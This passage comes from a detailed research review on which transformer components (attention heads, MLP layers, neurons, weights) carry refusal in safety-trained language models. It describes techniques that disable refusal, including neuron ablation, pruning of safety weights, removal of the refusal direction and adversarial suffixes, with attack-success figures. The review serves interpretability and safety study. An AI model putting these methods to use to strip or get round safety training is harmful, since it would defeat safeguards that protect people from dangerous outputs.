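These comparisons have a flaw, because the instruct models received their chat template and the base models did not. Weng and colleagues repeated the test on six pairs, giving both models identical plain text that ended in "Assistant response:". MLP net writing was again higher after post-training in all six. The increase was large in Llama-3.1-8B (from 1.1 to 6.2) and small in Gemma-2-9B (from 3.7 to 4.7) and Qwen3.5-9B (from 0.7 to 1.1). But the move toward late layers mostly disappeared. The final quarter's share rose in two pairs and fell in the other four. The researchers accept that depth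 depends on the context of the response and treat the increase in strength as the more consistent effect. The jump from 23% to 64% was therefore partly due to the chat templates.

### Whether refusal words favor late layers

A harder problem is that RES applies the last layer's decoder to every layer. Suppose a middle layer determines whether the model will refuse, but stores the result in a form that this decoder only weakly maps to the word "Sorry". RES would barely register that layer's contribution and would attribute the refusal to a late MLP layer that translated the result into words.

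A late MLP layer can also raise RES without adding any refusal signal of its own, by canceling unrelated content. The model rescales the vector to a standard size before converting it to vocabulary scores, so removing unrelated content makes the refusal signal from earlier components a larger share of the rescaled vector.

Weng and colleagues tested whether their choice of words mattered by trying three other word lists on three instruct models. One list follows Arditi and colleagues and uses only "I" on the refusal side. The other two came from the models' replies to a separate set of prompts. One contains the three tokens that best distinguish refusals from compliant answers, and the other contains the best eight. Including the original list, there were 12 combinations of model and word list. MLP net writing was higher than in the base model in all 12 and higher than attention's in 11.

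The exception was Qwen3-8B with the eight-token list, where attention scored 7.7 and the MLP layers 7.2. Attention had scored −1.9 in the same model with the original words. The new list included "illegal" and "instructions", so attention may have scored higher by copying words about the request's topic, but this is a guess. Either way, attention's contribution can depend heavily on which words count as refusal.

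These checks make it unlikely that the result is an accident of one word list. But they can't remove the advantage of late layers, because every list still consists of output words. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the largest single MLP contribution came from the very last layer, which is where a translation into words would show up. Siu and colleagues used a measure that doesn't rely on words and found instead that attention makes the largest single contributions to the refusal direction, though they examined only components before a chosen layer, which left out the late MLP layers.

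### When refusal appears in reasoning models

In models that write a chain of thought, researchers can measure when refusal writing happens as well as where. Weng and colleagues measured six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models at several points between the end of the prompt and the start of the answer. Probes could detect harm at every point, less well in the middle of the reasoning and better again at the end. MLP net writing stayed weak a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, then jumped to a median of 16.8 just before the first word of the answer. With reasoning switched off, the medians at the same point were 13.9 for the MLP layers and −1.5 for attention.

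They conclude that refusal writing is concentrated where the answer begins and doesn't build up during the reasoning. This is well supported for refusal words, but it is weaker evidence about when the outcome becomes fixed. In the middle of a chain of thought, the next word continues the reasoning, so "Sorry" is unlikely whether or not the model is going to refuse. The other word lists show the same jump, but they have the same limitation, because two came from the first eight tokens of visible answers and the third uses a typical first word of a refusal.

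Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested directly whether the reasoning affects refusal. They took 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, generated five chains of thought for each, and sampled five answers from each chain. In all four models they tested, answers from the same chain varied substantially less between refusing and complying than answers from different chains, whereas the variation would be the same if the reasoning had no effect. One of the four, Qwen3-8B, is also among the six models in the timing study.

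They then looked for the point in the chain that determines the outcome, using prompts where the outcome depended mostly on the choice of chain. In a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the first sentence often determined the outcome. On a prompt asking for instruction in identity theft, the answers had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.98 over 15 attempts, which is almost full compliance, when the chain began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", and 0.00 when it began with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft". In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the outcome emerged more gradually.

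On prompts like these, the reasoning text has already determined what the burst of refusal writing before the answer expresses. The two studies are compatible, and Weng and colleagues accept that reasoning can alter the computation leading up to the answer. But the timing result can't show that the late MLP layers determine whether the model refuses. The sentence-by-sentence test also deliberately used unusual prompts. On most prompts, the outcome depends less on which reasoning chain is used.

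### Patching attention and restoring the MLP layers

The interventions avoid some of these difficulties because researchers change the computation and measure the effect. Weng and colleagues first patched single layers in 31 combinations of model and reasoning mode. Copying one layer's MLP output from a harmful run into a harmless one generally raised the final RES, especially in later layers, and copying in the other direction lowered it. Copying an attention output also moved the final RES in the expected direction, but it had little effect on what the MLP layer in the same block wrote, so if attention acts through MLP layers, it must act mostly through later ones.

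A second experiment tested that link. The researchers chose a group of middle or late attention layers and a group of mostly later MLP layers with Sentinel, their method for diagnosing safety failures. They copied the attention outputs from a harmful run into a harmless one, which should push the model toward refusal. Then they did the same again while holding the chosen MLP layers at the outputs they had in the unmodified harmless run. If the push toward refusal travels through those MLP layers, holding them still should block it. The effect of patching attention splits exactly into a blocked part and a remainder:

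T = B + R

T is the change in final RES from patching attention alone. B is the part of T that disappears when the MLP outputs return to their original values, and R is the rest.

For a fair comparison, the researchers also restored attention outputs at the same later layers. They ran both versions on three models without reasoning, choosing the layers on 50 prompt pairs and testing on 50 others. Restoring MLP outputs removed 26.5% of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B, 79.4% in Qwen3-8B and 82.8% in Gemma-4-12B. Restoring attention outputs increased the effect by 15.4% in Llama and 34.6% in Qwen, and removed 19.2% of it in Gemma. The later MLP layers thus carried much more of the effect than the later attention layers did.

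The models' written replies changed as well. For the main experiment, with 100 prompt pairs, a judge model counted refusals of harmless prompts:

| Model, without reasoning | Unmodified | Attention patched | Attention patched, MLP outputs restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In Gemma, the reverse experiment also worked. Copying attention outputs from harmless runs raised compliance with harmful requests from 4 to 22 in 100, and restoring the MLP outputs brought it back to 5. The results were much weaker in other models. In Qwen3.5-9B, patching attention hardly altered the replies, and restoring the MLP outputs blocked only 19% of the change in RES in one direction and 11% in the other. In the three models tested with reasoning switched on, at most a few replies in 100 changed.

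In another control, the researchers restored a random set of later MLP layers. This also blocked part of the effect, which limits what the experiment can show about particular layers. In Qwen3-8B, the random set blocked about 30% of the effect, compared with 65% to 69% for the chosen layers. In Gemma, it blocked 74% in one direction and 84% in the other, nearly as much as the chosen layers (82% and 87%). The effect in Gemma therefore seems to depend on many of its later MLP layers.

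This experiment is the best evidence for the link between attention and the MLP layers, but its results are also consistent with attention producing refusal. The experiment starts by changing only attention outputs, and in Gemma this was enough to make the model refuse 44 more harmless requests out of 100. Holding an MLP layer fixed would block a refusal signal even if attention had already formed it and the layer only relayed it.

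### Neurons that carry safety training

Other researchers looked inside the MLP layers for the neurons responsible. An MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

m = n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + n₃v₃ + …

Each term belongs to one neuron. The number n is the neuron's activation, which depends on the input. The neuron multiplies the vector v by n and adds the result to the residual stream.

*Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, June 2024) was an early study of this kind, published the same month as the paper on the refusal direction. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained three base models, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, to follow instructions, then trained each one further on pairs of answers so that it would favor the less harmful one. They ranked neurons by how much their activations differed between the two stages. To test the top neurons, they ran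 the less safe model and, at every word of its reply, replaced those neurons' activations with the safer model's.

Patching about 20,000 neurons, between 2.9% and 5.7% of the total, recovered most of the safety gain from preference training. Chen and colleagues report recovering over 90% of the safer model's performance, a figure that seems to compare the final safety scores. Based on their scores on the main test, the share of the gain recovered was 100% for Llama-2, 97% for Mistral and 81% for Gemma. Patching the same number of random neurons in each layer had no effect, which rules out the possibility that any 20,000 activations from a safer model would work.

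The experiment scored replies with a model trained to rate how harmful they are, so it measured how safe answers were in general, not just whether the model refused. A more basic problem with using it to locate refusal is that both stages of training adjusted only the MLP layers, by learning a factor that scales each neuron's activation. The attention weights stayed fixed. The study therefore shows that a small share of MLP neurons can carry safety training when only the MLP layers can change, but not that ordinary training, which usually changes all the weights, would put it there.

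The paper also found that the vectors of the top safety neurons promoted conjunctions, closing brackets and words about food, among other things, rather than words related to safety. If neurons like these matter for refusal, a score based on refusal words would miss much of what they do. Many of the neurons were important for helpfulness too, and giving them the activations from a model trained to be helpful made the safer model's answers more harmful.

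### Contrastive neuron attribution

Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, needed far fewer neurons and no training. Their method, contrastive neuron attribution, applies the idea behind the refusal direction to single neurons. They record each neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt and compute

δ = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

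They select the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the largest differences in either direction, leaving out neurons that are highly active on almost any prompt. They then ablate the selected neurons by setting their activations to zero while the model writes its reply.

They tested eight instruct models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on the 100 harmful prompts in JailbreakBench. They had selected the neurons using a separate set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Refusals fell by more than half in six of the eight models. The largest fall was in Qwen2.5-7B, from 87% to 2%, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen fell from 78% to 8%. Refusals fell less in Llama-3.2-3B (84% to 47%) and Qwen2.5-3B (90% to 58%). General damage to the models is an unlikely explanation, because in a broader comparison their MMLU scores stayed within one point on average and their replies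 did not become repetitive.

The measure of refusal is weaker. Herring and colleagues counted refusals with a keyword classifier, but found in the same study that it labeled repetitive nonsense from another method as refusal. They also scored the replies with a judge model based on the StrongREJECT rubric. These scores improved by an average of 31% for the Qwen models but only 6% for the Llama models, whose refusals had fallen by 44% to 79%. Many of the Llama replies had apparently stopped sounding like refusals without becoming much more useful to someone with harmful aims.

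The baselines are also inconsistent, which adds to the doubt. The unmodified Llama-3.2-1B refuses 90% of the prompts in the main test but 43% in a comparison with another method. The paper attributes the difference to the smaller set of prompts (eight harmful and eight harmless) used to select the neurons in the comparison. But the baseline involves no ablation, so the choice of neurons should not affect it. The paper also reports no test with random neurons like the one Chen and colleagues ran. The search covered only MLP neurons, so it doesn't compare them with attention heads.

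Herring and colleagues then applied the method to the eight matching base models. They found neurons with similar differences in activation, again mostly in late layers, but report that changing them altered only the content of the text. The base version of Llama-3.2-1B repeated the question when asked how to pick a lock. After the researchers ablated the neurons, it described lock picking as a skill that people can learn. They infer that post-training turns an existing ability to distinguish prompts into a "refusal gate".

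That inference may be right, but base models are a poor control because they refuse so little to begin with. Seven of the eight refused between 2% and 20% of the prompts before any intervention. Refusals did fall where there was more room, from 35% to 21% in the largest Qwen and from 12% to 3% in the largest Llama. In the two pairs compared in detail, the base and instruct models also shared only 8.5% and 14% of their top 200 refusal neurons. After post-training, refusal seems to depend on mostly different neurons in the same layers.

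The paper's most informative control used the same search to find neurons for two tasks unrelated to safety, naming capital cities and matching verbs to their subjects. In Llama-3.2-1B's instruct version, the last three layers contained 87% of the top 200 refusal neurons, 86.5% of the neurons for capitals and 82.5% of those for verbs. This method finds mostly late-layer neurons for anything that affects the next word, so we learn little about refusal in particular from finding its neurons there. The same caution applies to the late MLP writing that Weng and colleagues measured.

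### Copying the weights of a safer model

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copy some of the weights from a safety-trained model into a less safe model with the same architecture. They then read the replies to see whether the less safe model now refuses, rather than relying on refusal words or internal scores.

In the larger test, the safer model was RealSafe-R1-7B and the recipient was the DeepSeek reasoning model it was made from. The test used 100 harmful prompts that RealSafe refused and the DeepSeek model answered. Copying all the attention weights produced 8 refusals, and copying all the MLP weights produced 61. In smaller tests on this pair and a pair of Llama models, using three sets of 30 prompts, copying the MLP weights always produced at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights.

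This strongly supports the claim that safety training mostly changes the MLP layers, at least in these two pairs. The main reservation is that the MLP layers of these models contain several times as many weights as the attention layers, and Zong and colleagues did not compare equal numbers of weights. Copying the MLP weights also transferred some of the safer model's mistakes. It produced 33 refusals on 100 harmless prompts, selected in a similar way to expose unnecessary refusals, while copying the attention weights produced 2.

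The results on depth fit less well with the idea that late layers produce refusal. When the researchers copied MLP weights four layers at a time, layers 8 to 11 had the largest effect in the 100-prompt test, though they restored only 13 refusals. A search for the best combination also picked them first in all six smaller tests. These models have 28 and 32 layers, so that block is well before the final quarter. Copying both the attention and the MLP weights of the last five layers restored 8 refusals out of 100, the same number as copying the first five or the middle five. If post-training had put refusal mainly into the late MLP layers, the last five should have done better. More likely, training changes MLP weights across much of the network, and the late layers turn the combined result into words.

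## The case that refusal is spread across both kinds of component

Zong and colleagues could not fully restore refusal by copying attention weights or MLP weights alone. Copying attention weights produced 8 refusals and copying MLP weights produced 61, so at least 31 of the original 100 were restored by neither and may require both kinds of component together. This fits a third view of refusal, in which many attention and MLP layers each add part of the refusal signal to the residual stream. If refusal depends on the total, it can't be attributed to only one kind of component.

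This view would also explain why removing a single component often does nothing. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) zeroed each attention head of a small Qwen model in turn, and refusal never dropped. The view doesn't imply that every layer matters equally. Siu and colleagues, who provide the most detailed evidence for joint assembly, found that a minority of layers can reproduce most of the effect, and they reject the idea that the refusal direction is spread diffusely through the network.

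### Removing the direction from individual layers

Instead of removing the refusal direction from the residual stream, as Arditi and colleagues did, Siu and colleagues remove it from the outputs of chosen attention and MLP layers before these enter the stream. If v is a layer's output and r is the refusal direction, the layer adds

v′ = v − (v · r / ‖r‖²) r

instead of v. It still contributes everything else in its output, and the layers outside the chosen set work as usual. Siu and colleagues treat each attention layer as one component, so their results don't distinguish between its heads.

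They tested four chat models, the largest of which has 24 billion parameters. In each model they found the layer l* where removing the refusal direction from the residual stream produced the most harmful answers, then examined the l* attention layers, l* MLP layers and embedding that come before it. In Gemma-2-2B, l* is 13, which gives 27 components and about 134 million possible sets. That was too many to test, so they used a two-stage elimination.

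The first stage starts with the direction removed from every component's output. The researchers then restore components one at a time, always choosing the one whose restoration matters least. They judge this by how strongly activations on harmful prompts still point along r at layer l*, which is quick to measure because the model doesn't have to write answers. They stop when restoring another component would undo more than 5% of the original reduction.

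The second stage continues in the same way but uses written answers. The model responds to 463 harmful prompts, and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, labels the replies. The researchers restore whichever component lowers attack success the least, and stop when any further restoration would lower it by more than 5 percentage points. The components not restored are the selected set, which they test on 512 other prompts.

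| Model | Components examined | Selected attention layers | Selected MLP layers | Selected share of components | Share of full effect kept | Attack success using only the excluded components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 27 | 5 | 8 | 48.1% | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 29 | 2 | 9 | 37.9% | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35 | 2 | 8 | 28.6% | 100.5% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39 | 4 | 7 | 28.2% | 90.9% | 34.6% |

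The full effect is the attack success achieved by removing the direction from the stream at layer l*. The four selected sets contain 32 MLP layers and 13 attention layers in total, and each set includes both kinds.

The last column comes from a complement test, in which Siu and colleagues removed the direction only from the components outside the selected set. Gemma and Phi still gave almost no harmful answers, so the selected layers' output was enough to keep them refusing. Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers to more than a third of the prompts, so in that model those components must also contribute to refusal. Siu and colleagues suggest that Qwen and Mistral encode refusal more redundantly.

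Because of redundancy, the selected sets also aren't unique. At the start of the second stage, restoring any single component made almost no difference in any model. At 55% to 73% of the steps in that stage, two or more components were practically tied for removal from the set. Siu and colleagues repeated the stage with random tie-breaking and compared four sets for each model. Between 8 and 12 components appeared in all four sets, and another 3 to 9 appeared in only some. The results also depend on the first-stage threshold. When the researchers let that stage undo 10% of the reduction instead of 5%, attack success in Qwen3-4B fell from 89% to 69%. The claim that a stable core of layers exists is therefore safer than the claim that each model's list is its refusal circuit.

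Some evidence suggests that the selected layers are specific to refusal. Removing the direction from every examined component of Phi-4-mini lowered its MMLU score by 22.4 points, while the sparse intervention lowered it by 2.0. But the sparse intervention also acted on only about half of the residual stream's dimensions, so the choice of layers may not explain the whole difference.

### A shared push and a selective signal

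MLP layers outnumber attention layers in every set, but attention layers supply the largest individual shares of the refusal direction. Siu and colleagues explain this by comparing what each layer writes on harmful and harmless prompts. MLP layers generally push toward refusal by similar amounts on both. Several attention layers push toward refusal on harmful prompts but have little effect, or the opposite effect, on harmless ones. The contrast is especially clear at attention layer 13 of Phi-4-mini. Frank found that model's gate head in the same layer, if the two papers number layers the same way.

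Both kinds of layer could then be necessary for refusal. Suppose a model refuses when the total push toward refusal exceeds 10. Its MLP layers add 8 on every prompt, and its attention layers add 5 on harmful prompts and nothing on harmless ones. The totals are 13 and 8, so the model refuses only the harmful prompts. Attribution would credit only attention, because attention accounts for the whole difference. But removing either contribution would stop refusal, since the harmful total would fall to 5 without the MLP layers' push and to 8 without attention's.

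The same reasoning suggests a weakness in the elimination procedure, which removes everything a layer writes along r, including any contribution that is the same on harmful and harmless prompts. Marshall and colleagues raised this baseline problem about setting a direction to zero. Some MLP layers may be in the selected sets because removing their constant contribution takes the model well below its normal level along r for harmless prompts, rather than because they respond to harm. Replacing each layer's value along r with its average on harmless prompts would test this.

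In Qwen3-4B, the MLP layers in blocks 12 and 14 have negative shares of the refusal direction, which Siu and colleagues interpret as writing against refusal. (Yin and colleagues also found attention heads that suppress refusal.) Yet dropping either MLP layer from the selected set would lower attack success by about 0.1, which is odd if the layer opposes refusal. A possible explanation is that the shares come from differences between prompts. A layer that pushes toward refusal on every prompt, but less on harmful ones, gets a negative share even though removing its push would still weaken refusal.

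The refusal direction is concentrated in about half of the residual stream's dimensions, and using only those preserves most of the effect. The individual layers' outputs don't look like small copies of this direction. Their largest values fall in different dimensions from layer to layer and don't cluster in the ones that matter most for refusal. Siu and colleagues conclude that the pattern emerges only when the stream adds the outputs together. This is the best support for the idea that the layers produce refusal jointly, although it only describes average outputs.

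Whether attention appears to carry more of refusal than the MLP layers also depends on the method and on how much of the network the method covers. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) reports that a gradient-based method attributed refusal mostly to the MLP layers' output weights, and in Llama-3.1-8B these were concentrated in the early layers and the final one. Siu and colleagues left out the part of the network that includes the final layer.

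### Separating safety weights from useful weights

In an earlier pruning study, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for refusal in individual weights across both kinds of layer. They tried to disable the safety training of Llama-2-chat models without damaging the models' other abilities. This was difficult because weights that matter for refusing also tend to matter for producing any text. When they pruned the weights most important for refusal in the 7-billion-parameter model, its average accuracy on six reasoning and reading tasks fell from 0.58 to about 0.35.

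Their solution was to score every weight twice. The score is the average of |W · ∂L/∂W|, which is the pruning score of Orgad and colleagues with the sign ignored. One score used harmful requests paired with refusals, and the other used ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. They then took the top q% of weights for safety and excluded any that were also in the top p% for usefulness:

S(p, q) = (top q% for safety) − (top p% for usefulness)

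With p and q both set to 5, this selected 2.41% of the weights. Pruning them raised attack success on ordinary harmful prompts from about 0 to 0.92 and lowered average accuracy to 0.51. The researchers checked replies against a list of refusal phrases, so some successes may have been useless answers.

Pruning even fewer weights made the model vulnerable to adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text added to a prompt to get past refusal. The original 13-billion-parameter model resisted every suffix that Wei and colleagues tried. After they pruned 0.66% of its weights, the attack success rate was 0.82 with suffixes and 0.30 without them. Removing a small set of safety weights can therefore leave a model that still refuses most plain requests but has little resistance to jailbreaks.

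The selected weights are in both attention and MLP layers, but the method makes this almost inevitable. Wei and colleagues chose the top q% separately within each row of every weight matrix, so each matrix supplied the same proportion of safety candidates. The study therefore shows that removing a sparse set of weights across the network is enough to disable refusal, but not that refusal is naturally spread this way. Ranking all the weights together might have selected them mostly from a few layers.

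For each matrix in the smaller model, Wei and colleagues listed the top 5% of weights for safety and the top 5% for usefulness, then divided the number of weights on both lists by the number on at least one. This overlap was lower in MLP layers than in attention layers. A second method, which compared the main directions in the matrices' outputs, gave the same result. The researchers infer that MLP layers keep safety and general ability more separate. That would make it easier to damage refusal selectively in MLP layers, but it doesn't mean those layers contribute more to refusal.

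They also tested whether refusal depends on the attention heads that recognize harm. More than half of the smaller model's 1,024 heads could separate harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Pruning between 10 and 300 of the most accurate heads was consistently less effective than pruning the selected weights, comparing models with the same remaining accuracy. Many heads evidently contain information about harm, but how well a head encodes it is a poor predictor of whether refusal depends on that head. The experiment isn't a fair comparison of attention and MLP layers, though, because it compares pruning whole heads with pruning individually chosen weights.

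### Refusal in models without attention

Some language models refuse harmful requests without having any attention heads. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, studied several of them, chiefly Falcon-Mamba-7B, a *state-space model* with neither attention nor separate MLP layers. A state-space model reads the tokens in order and keeps a fixed-size memory, the state h. At token t, each layer of Falcon-Mamba updates its state from the input x and computes an output y:

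h_t = exp(Δ_t A) h_{t−1} + (Δ_t B_t) x_t

y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t

A and D are fixed after training, while Δ, B and C depend on the current token. Δ controls how much each token changes the state. A transformer can access the earlier word "bomb" through attention, but this model has to carry the information forward in h. Each layer still adds its output y to a residual stream.

Bosco and Srinivasan trained probes on these quantities and tested them on harmful and harmless prompts with matched wording and length. A probe that used only surface features scored an AUC of 0.54, close to guessing. Probes on B and C scored 0.79 and 0.78, a probe on Δ scored 0.95, and one on the layer's output scored 0.99. Although harm was easy to detect from Δ, holding Δ constant left refusal unchanged.

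They then tested whether a refusal direction from a transformer would also work in Falcon-Mamba. Because the same dimension means different things in the two models, they ran both on the same prompts and found the rotation that brought one model's activations as close as possible to the other's. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, whereas a more flexible mapping could have stretched the space until it produced Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction. They rotated the transformer's direction into Falcon-Mamba and removed it there. As a control, they removed a random direction that had gone through the same rotation.

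| Model and place of removal | Source of the direction | Attack success before | Rotated direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, layer output | Llama-3.1-8B | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba, layer output | Mistral-7B | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6, output of its recurrent part | Llama-3.1-8B | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, state-space output | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
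| Zamba2, attention output | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

In Falcon-Mamba, the model's own directions raised attack success to 41.5%, and the rotated directions worked about as well. The evidence is weaker for RWKV-6, a recurrent model, because removing a random direction also produced many harmful answers. In Zamba2, a hybrid of attention and state-space layers, refusal was far more sensitive to changes in the state-space outputs than to changes in the attention outputs. The small effect at the attention outputs could be due to chance.

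Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that the models share one representation of refusal. The rotation is less independent evidence for this than it may seem. In RWKV-6, the rotated direction was almost identical to the model's own (cosine similarity 1.00), but a fit to harmful and harmless prompts could produce this match mainly by aligning the two models' harmful–harmless differences. A better test held out whole categories of harm. On the hardest one, a rotated probe scored 0.75 and Falcon-Mamba's own probe scored 0.78, so similar cases seem to be difficult for both models.

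Falcon-Mamba, a model without attention, has a direction whose removal weakens refusal. Refusal therefore doesn't require attention, only some way to carry information between tokens. The experiment can't show which components carry refusal in transformers, because such a model may produce the same behavior differently.

Bosco and Srinivasan calculated a refusal direction from the MLP outputs of each of two transformers and added it to those outputs during a jailbreak. Attack success fell from 100% to 0% in Mistral-7B and from 27.5% to 2.5% in Llama-3.1-8B, and the replies remained coherent. Directions calculated from attention outputs also reduced attack success in both models. Each kind of output therefore contains a usable refusal direction, as the joint view predicts. However, the MLP layers may only be relaying what attention wrote earlier.

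### More than one refusal direction

The evidence so far that both kinds of component build refusal together has mostly concerned a single refusal direction per model. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, argue that there are several. They search for directions by gradient descent (repeated small adjustments that reduce an error) instead of subtracting average activations. A direction succeeds if removing it makes the model answer harmful prompts, adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it barely changes answers to harmless prompts.

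They first looked for whole regions of such directions. Given perpendicular vectors b₁ to b_N, the region is a *cone* made up of all their combinations with non-negative weights:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

With two vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. The researchers trained the vectors so that directions throughout the cone would control refusal, then tested 256 random directions from each cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As they added dimensions, the weakest directions became less effective, particularly in smaller models. In Gemma-2-2B, performance dropped considerably beyond four dimensions.

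A cone doesn't prove that there are several mechanisms, because perpendicular directions can still affect each other. Removing one in an early layer changes the input to later layers, which may then add less of the other. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing either the standard refusal direction or a new one perpendicular to it weakened the other in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition, calling two directions λ and μ *representationally independent* if, at every layer, removing μ leaves the cosine similarity between the activation and λ unchanged, and vice versa.

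They found several directions that came close to this condition and still controlled refusal, though each new one was less effective than the last. In Gemma-2-2B, removing more of them together steadily increased attack success, and removing four or more worked better than removing the standard direction. Combining standard directions from different layers brought no such gain. This is good evidence that the new directions capture different parts of refusal. The main reservation is that the search used the same target answers for every direction, which the researchers had generated with the standard direction. They note that this may have limited how different the new directions could be.

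Later results leave it unclear how important the extra directions are. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) extracts a ranked list of directions and finds that removing the others without the first is much less effective. In Qwen3-8B, adding the second direction caused some refusals but soon produced nonsense, the third and fourth had almost no effect, and the fifth caused no refusals. The paper does not establish whether these results reflect the model or an implementation mistake.

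The directions also vary with the reason for refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates separate directions for 11 categories, including requests the model cannot carry out and requests that are too vague. Cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Even so, adding any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. Different signals may lead to a common final step, in which case different layers could write them even though the resulting behavior is similar.

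Siu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers one direction at one layer, not everything that controls refusal. A layer outside their selected sets could still write a second direction, and the split between attention and MLP layers might differ for that direction. Checking this would require repeating the elimination for each direction, and one direction took 354 to 446 rounds of testing per model.

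## Why ablation, probing and attribution give different answers

Much of the disagreement about which components carry refusal comes from using different tests. Frank ranked the attention heads in Qwen3-8B by attribution, by the effect of weakening a direction in each head's activation, and by the effect of swapping activations between prompts. A different head came first each time. A model small enough to work out by hand shows how this can happen.

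### A toy model of refusal

Suppose that one attention head and one late MLP layer matter for refusal. On harmful prompts, the head writes 0.05 toward refusal. The MLP layer adds 3.00 if it receives at least 0.04, and otherwise adds nothing. On harmless prompts, both write 0. The model refuses when the total exceeds 1. For a harmful prompt, the total is

0.05 + 3.00 = 3.05

and the model refuses. The head supplies 0.05 / 3.05 of this, or 1.6%, so attribution names the MLP layer. But if we delete the head, the MLP layer receives 0 and adds nothing, and the total falls to 0. If we delete the MLP layer instead, the total falls to 0.05. Either deletion stops refusal, so ablation names both components.

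If a second head also writes 0.05 on harmful prompts, the MLP layer receives 0.10 and the total is 3.10. Deleting one head still leaves enough to trigger the MLP layer, so the total falls only to 3.05. Someone who deleted the heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although deleting both stops refusal completely.

| Test | Components named, one head | Components named, two heads |
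|---|---|---|
| Attribution | MLP layer (98.4%) | MLP layer (96.8%) |
| Deleting one component at a time | Head, MLP layer | MLP layer |
| Deleting both heads together | Does not apply | The two heads as a pair |
| Copying one component's output into a harmless run | Head, MLP layer | Both heads, MLP layer |
| Probing each component's output | Head, MLP layer | Both heads, MLP layer |
| Probing the residual stream before and after each component | Head | The earlier head |

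With two heads, copying in one head's output causes refusal but deleting that head doesn't prevent it, as with Arditi's six heads in Llama-2.

In the last row, the earlier head makes harmful and harmless prompts perfectly separable, so no later component can improve the probe's score, even though the toy model's MLP layer supplies nearly all of the final signal. Weng and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models, where early attention outputs made the prompts easier to separate and MLP outputs did not. Probing each output separately has a different weakness, because it would also pick out a head that writes the request's topic in a direction no other component reads, even though deleting that head would change nothing.

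Single deletions miss the two heads because of the threshold. If the MLP layer instead added 60 times its input, deleting one head would halve the total, from 6.10 to 3.05. Real layers can respond more gradually than a switch, so a single deletion may have a partial effect.

Siu and colleagues work in the other direction, neutralizing every component and then restoring them one by one. In the two-head model, restoring any one component leaves the model unable to refuse, so the first step is a three-way tie. If the procedure restores a head first, it can then restore the other head as well, and only the MLP layer stays neutralized. If it restores the MLP layer first, both heads must stay neutralized. Either set is enough to stop refusal. The real models were less ambiguous, since a core of components stayed neutralized under random tie-breaking.

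### What the experimenter removes

"Removing a head" can mean zeroing its output, flattening its attention pattern or removing one direction from what it writes. Suppose the toy head attends only to the word "bomb" in a prompt of 20 tokens. After flattening, "bomb" gets a twentieth of the head's attention and contributes 0.0025, too little to trigger the MLP layer. Refusal stops, as it does after zeroing, but the flattened head also writes information from the other 19 positions, which could cause other damage.

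In Llama-2-7b-chat, Zhou and colleagues found very little overlap between the ten heads that ranked highest under flattening and the ten that ranked highest when they shrank each head's output. Shrinking heads chosen for a whole dataset had almost no effect, but shrinking heads chosen separately for each query raised attack success by an average of 0.22 on one query set and 0.30 on another. A claim that a head is important for safety therefore means little unless it specifies the method of removal and the prompts.

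Removing a direction is narrower than either of these, and it can miss a head that triggers refusal. Suppose the toy head writes its 0.05 along a direction for harm, and the MLP layer reads that signal and writes 3.00 along a separate direction for refusal. Zeroing the head stops refusal, but removing the refusal direction from the head's output has no effect because the head never wrote along it. Zhao and colleagues found evidence that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, so this could happen in real models. Siu and colleagues' lists may leave out such heads.

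Comparing heads with MLP layers also requires using the same test on both. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* uses attribution for heads and zeroing for MLP layers. In the toy model with one head, those tests would give the head a score of 0.05 and the MLP layer a score of 3.00, a sixtyfold difference, whereas zeroing each in turn would give 3.05 and 3.00. The paper doesn't present its scores as a full account of the circuit, and they shouldn't be used to decide which kind of component matters more.

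### Self-repair and hidden backups

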